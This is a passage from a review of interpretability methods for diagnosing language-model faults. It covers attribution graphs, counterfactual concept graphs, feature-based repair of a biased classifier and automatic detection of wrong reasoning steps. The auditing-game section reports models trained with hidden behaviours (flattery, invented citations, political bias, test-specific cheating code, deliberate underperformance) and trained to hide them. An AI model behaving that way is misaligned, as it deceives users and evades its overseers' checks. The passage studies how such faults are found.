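In one example, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and correctly answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the original model weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. The graph contains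 a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well, so the model also uses a shortcut.

Other checks provide weaker evidence than they seem to. Lindsey and colleagues intervene by holding part of the network at chosen values, which guarantees that some direct effects agree with the graph. Some indirect effects in a graph may not exist in the original model. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

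### How often the graphs give insight

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic gives a similar warning in its summary of the research and adds that some of the mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools.

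The estimate records how often the researchers were satisfied, so it doesn't measure how often they were right. They were experts reading graphs from their own software. They report that a trained reader can identify the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within an hour or two, before any follow-up experiments. They also found the raw graphs of little use without an interactive display, which takes time to learn.

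Two of their cases involve faulty outputs. In one, the model gave a false answer when asked to name a paper by a particular author. The researchers found that the model's features for being unable to answer are active by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. They found some evidence that the model invented an answer because it recognised the author's name, though it didn't know the author's papers. This is a diagnosis because it identifies a step that went wrong and suggests what should change.

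The other case is a model that researchers deliberately trained to get high scores from *reward models*, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. These reward models supposedly gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features representing the reward models' biases contributed only weakly to this answer, while general recipe features contributed much more. Yet suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables", so a reader who looked only at the strongest arrows could have wrongly dismissed them.

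In both cases, the researchers knew what was wrong with the output before they read the graph. Finding a fault that nobody suspects is harder, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation. If an expert finds nothing alarming in a graph, that is only modest evidence that the model is safe.

### A graph of concepts instead of features

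An attribution graph explains one answer in terms of features that someone must first interpret. A doctor might prefer a graph of familiar concepts that covers all of a model's answers on a task. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, produce such graphs by questioning the model, without looking inside it. In one of their tasks, a language model reads descriptions of symptoms and diagnoses migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The method has four stages:

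1. The model diagnoses each description. The software uses these diagnoses in place of the correct ones, since the aim is to explain the model.
2. The model proposes concepts that distinguish the illnesses, such as sensitivity to light, and records which illnesses each concept supports in each description.
3. The model rewrites descriptions to change one concept at a time. For example, it might replace a headache that gets worse in the light with a headache that began this morning. The software keeps a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. Repeating this for 11 rounds produces chains of altered texts.
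4. An algorithm infers a causal graph from the concepts and diagnoses in the altered texts.

The altered texts matter because the original descriptions may contain too few combinations of symptoms to separate their effects. Researchers studying a language model can easily create the missing combinations, which they could not do in real patients to study a disease.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested the graphs on three language models and three tasks. For each variable, they trained a simple statistical model to predict its value from its parents in the graph, and compared this with predictions from other sets of concepts. On the medical task, the parents predicted the language models' diagnoses with 63% to 67% accuracy. The alternatives averaged 56% to 61%, and guessing would give 33%. In every comparison across the three tasks, predictions from the parents were more accurate than the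 average alternative, by 1 to 11 percentage points. The graphs also stopped changing as the software added more altered texts.

These results show that the graphs contain information about the models' answers, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness. The average alternative is easy to beat because it includes sets with very few concepts. A variable's effects can also predict it as accurately as its causes can. In the small lung-disease model, inflammation is good evidence of smoking, so a graph with the arrow between them reversed could do well on this kind of test. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly check longer causal chains.

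The model also describes the concepts in separate prompts, so it may not have used them when it made the diagnosis. The method assumes that the text affects the diagnosis only through the listed concepts. If a patient's spelling influenced the model but nobody had listed spelling as a concept, the graph would have no arrow for it.

The researchers evaluated the graphs with software and did not test whether people could use them. They found that models using similar concepts for the medical task had different graphs, and they suggest that these differences should matter when choosing between models. One way to test this is to ask doctors to use the graphs to predict which patients each model will fail on.

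### Removing the features that do not belong

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used an extracted graph to repair a model. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using a small language model, Pythia-70M. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could learn to use gender in place of profession.

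The researchers obtained features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network similar to a transcoder that breaks up a model's internal activity into features without imitating the computation that produced it. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy. The basic measure is a feature's *indirect effect*:

IE = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Here m measures the model's performance on the text x, and a is the feature's activity. The formula compares the model's performance with the feature switched off to its performance with the feature left alone. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the researchers approximated the effects of many features at once and kept the 67 with large effects.

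Marks and colleagues judged these features themselves, by reading the passages that activated each one and looking at which words it made more likely. They decided that 55 of the 67 were irrelevant to profession, many because they concerned gender, and switched off all 55. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
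|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by the researchers | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed by software that had gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier got wrong most often. The repair removed almost all of the classifier's reliance on gender, and after retraining, the classifier was about as accurate as one that had never had the fault. The repair required no biographies of male nurses or female professors, which is useful because such examples may not exist when someone discovers a real fault.

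However, the judges had planted the fault and knew it was gender. The method doesn't require this knowledge, but the experiment can't show how well someone without it would do. Gender features are also easy to tell apart from nursing features, whereas a doctor might struggle to decide whether a feature for a particular hospital department is relevant to a diagnosis. The main comparison doesn't include random removals, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues used to show that people's choices mattered.

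The graph's arrows contributed little to the repair. The researchers considered the features one at a time, so they needed only a short list of influential, interpretable features. They tried the same procedure with ordinary neurons and gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that interpretable variables help than that a causal graph does.

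A separate part of the paper shows what happens when a graph has to be small enough to read. Marks and colleagues studied how the same language model chooses a singular or plural verb, and measured how much of its performance a graph accounts for:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula, m(C) is performance when only the parts in the graph work normally, m(M) is the whole model's performance, and m(∅) is performance when every part is fixed at its average. A score of 1 means the graph accounts for all the performance. The researchers cut one graph to 86 nodes to keep the labelling manageable, and the reduced graph scored 0.21. The labelled steps made sense, but most of the model's performance depended on parts the graph left out.

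### Detecting wrong steps automatically

Software can find signs of error in attribution graphs. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model that writes out its reasoning step by step. They replaced some of its components with transcoders and made an attribution graph for each step. They reduced each graph to statistics, such as the number of active features and the density of the arrows, and trained a classifier to predict from these whether the step was correct.

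The table gives the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many correct steps the graph method would flag if set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Best other method | Graph method | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37.1% |
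| True-or-false logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79.2% |
| School mathematics problems | 62.6% | 70.2% | 79.6% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but false alarms would be a problem in practice. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, so to catch 19 of the 20 mistakes in 10,000 steps, someone would also have to check about 7,900 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say that the method needs too much computing power to be a practical checker, and present it as a way to study how reasoning fails.

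This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' result that an explanation computed from a model can't reveal the model's errors to someone who knows nothing about the task, because the classifier had learned from thousands of steps that an outside source had marked as right or wrong. What it learned did not transfer well between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on the school problems, below a simpler method that used only the model's output probabilities. One trained on the school problems scored 45.8% on logic, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did much better, so a user would need labelled mistakes from the kind of task she cares about.

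A person looking at the same graphs might not see what the classifier detects. Wrong and correct steps differ clearly on average in some single statistics, such as the number of active features, but the classifier's accuracy comes from combining many of them. Many wrong steps also have graphs that resemble those of correct steps. The arrangement of the arrows, which a person would probably look at first, mattered least. Without the statistics about it, the classifier flagged 39.2% of correct arithmetic steps as wrong, up from 37.1%. Without the statistics about how active and influential the features were, it flagged 49.1%. Even with a perfect classifier, a user would still have to find out why a step is wrong.

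Zhao and colleagues also corrected the model's errors in a few cases. In one, the model had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 when it should have added them. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers used the statistics it relied on to find an unusually active feature that they associated with multiplication. When they switched off the feature and ran the step again, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was not active enough.

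In these examples, people used a graph to locate a cause and confirmed it with an intervention. But they had developed the method themselves, and they present the repairs as a proof of concept. Switching off the multiplication feature is also a local edit, since a model that never used this feature could fail on problems where it should multiply first.

### Searching for a hidden fault

Diagnosis is harder when nobody has pointed out a wrong answer. Researchers study this with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and another group tries to discover it. Samuel Marks and others ran one in 2025 with a model that secretly pursued high scores from reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. In another 2025 game, on models that deliberately did badly in tests, questioning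 the models from outside was not enough to identify them.

Games with human teams are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and had it examine 56 models. They had trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess to it, which produced four models per behaviour.

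The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end of each investigation, the investigator made ten guesses and succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

| What the investigator had | Access to internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
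| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Chat and messages the model wrote as if it were the user | No | 53.2% |
| Chat and replies whose opening words were chosen in advance | No | 51.6% |
| Chat and replies after internal changes meant to increase honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three most successful conditions, another AI wrote many different inputs and returned all the results to the investigator. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat. Much of the advantage therefore came from trying a wide range of inputs.

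The tools that used the model's internals helped only with some models. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on a second set, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the two sets trained more strongly against confessing. Each set had the same number of models, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

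Averages can obscure individual successes. One model had a hidden scepticism about laws regulating AI. In one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to AI policy, which led the investigator to ask about them. But the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts when it could see the model's continuations of varied texts, so it didn't need the model's internals to find this fault.

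The investigator also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the specific tests. The sparse autoencoder produced features about programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In other cases, using a tool led it away from questions that would have worked. After the internal changes meant to increase honesty, models often output confessions to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false confessions.

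AuditBench therefore gives some reason to doubt that access to a model's internals is enough to find its faults. It is less informative about causal graphs, because none of the internal tools provided one. The sparse autoencoder listed features without showing how they affected each other or the output. A causal graph might have shown the investigator which features mattered, or given it more material to misread. People might also use the tools differently from Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable AI investigators to need less help using them.

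The game's task also differs from tracing an error to its source. An investigator who correctly reports that a model flatters users has identified a fault but hasn't located the part of the model responsible. Questioning the model may be the better way to identify a fault but be no help in locating its source.

### When several graphs pass the same tests

Someone who uses a graph to locate a fault needs it to show where the computation happens. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that standard tests may not establish whether a graph does this. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could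 check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively. They looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right output without the rest, and found 85 that worked perfectly. These circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations as logical steps, an average of about 536 each. Most of these interpretations conflict, because they describe different steps or place the same steps in different neurons.

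Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network. The standard test for this is an *interchange intervention*. For example, to check if certain neurons record whether both inputs are 1, a researcher runs the network on two different inputs, copies the state of those neurons from one run into the other, and sees whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The team tried two algorithms, and both passed perfectly in several places in the network.

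In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that this test can become meaningless. A variable may be spread across many neurons, so researchers use a mathematical function, called an *alignment map*, to translate the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that if there is no limit on the map's complexity, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, on completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to", where the answer is "Anna". With a sufficiently powerful map, these models passed 100% of the interchange tests for an algorithm that solves this task.

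One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones, which combine neurons by weighted sums. This avoids the problem in the proof, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to decide how complicated a map to allow. They also found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as a language model was trained, so a simple map may itself be evidence that a model has learned something like the algorithm.

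Méloux and colleagues consider several replies to their result. Researchers could prefer the smallest circuit, but in these experiments size did not single out one explanation, and a slightly larger circuit might be the right one. They could also require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. The problem may also be limited to toy networks, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model to check. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. But the number rose steeply with network size, and Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits.

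An explanation doesn't have to be unique to help people predict what a model will do, since two accounts that always give the same predictions are equally useful for that. Having more than one possible explanation is a bigger problem for repair. Suppose a language model flags patients partly because of a hospital's name, and this information reaches the answer by two routes. Either route alone could be enough to reproduce the model's behaviour in a test, so an engineer might see a graph with only one of them. If she removes that route, the model will go on using the other. This is plausible, because Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel for almost every prompt they investigated.

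An engineer with only one graph can't tell from it whether there are others. She can test her repair on new cases, including some where the hospital's name suggests the wrong answer. If the fault persists, she knows the graph was incomplete, but she may have no better idea where to look next.
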